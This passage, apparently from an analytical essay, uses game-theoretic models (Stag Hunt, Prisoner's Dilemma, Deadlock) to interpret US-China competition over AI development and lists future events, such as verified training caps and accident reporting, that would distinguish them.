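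Deadlock is the simplest explanation for why neither country has proposed a limit. Analysts told Reuters in September that neither side had shown serious interest in slowing development. Trump believes the United States is ahead, and a leader who expects to win may prefer racing over any agreement. The November chip rule could strengthen this preference by weakening China's project. But Trump could also be bargaining, as Fearon thinks American officials were in the 1950s.

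An incident channel makes sense in all three games, because two governments determined to race would still want to avoid a war started by a malfunction. Its existence therefore doesn't help to tell them apart. Taken at face value, the public statements fit Deadlock slightly better than the alternatives, at least for the United States, but neither government has yet had to respond to a serious offer of verified limits. These moves would be more revealing:

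| Future event | Stag Hunt with low trust | Prisoner's Dilemma with cheap talk | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government receives proof that its rival has paused its most advanced training | it pauses too | it continues unless it fears retaliation | it continues |
| The rival offers a temporary cap with reliable inspections | it accepts | it accepts only if breaches bring penalties | it refuses, even with penalties |
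| A cap comes up for renewal and leaving carries no penalty | it renews if it expects the rival to comply | it leaves | it would not have joined without compensation |

A refusal would be ambiguous, because a government might reject an inspection that exposed military secrets or hold out for better terms. If it still refused after its rival offered less intrusive checks and a larger share of the benefits, Deadlock would become the more likely explanation.

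The Miami summit is the first opportunity to learn more. If the joint guardrails turn out to be a pledge to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, all three readings will remain possible, because both governments want that anyway. A verifiable cap on training would count strongly against Deadlock. The truce's expiry in January is a poorer test, since a dispute over farm purchases or tariffs could end the truce even if both governments wanted limits on AI.

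The response to the first serious AI accident could also be informative. A government that promptly reported an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies, and supplied evidence its rival could check, would give up some secrecy and prestige. That sacrifice would make the report a stronger signal than anything either government has said about AI so far.
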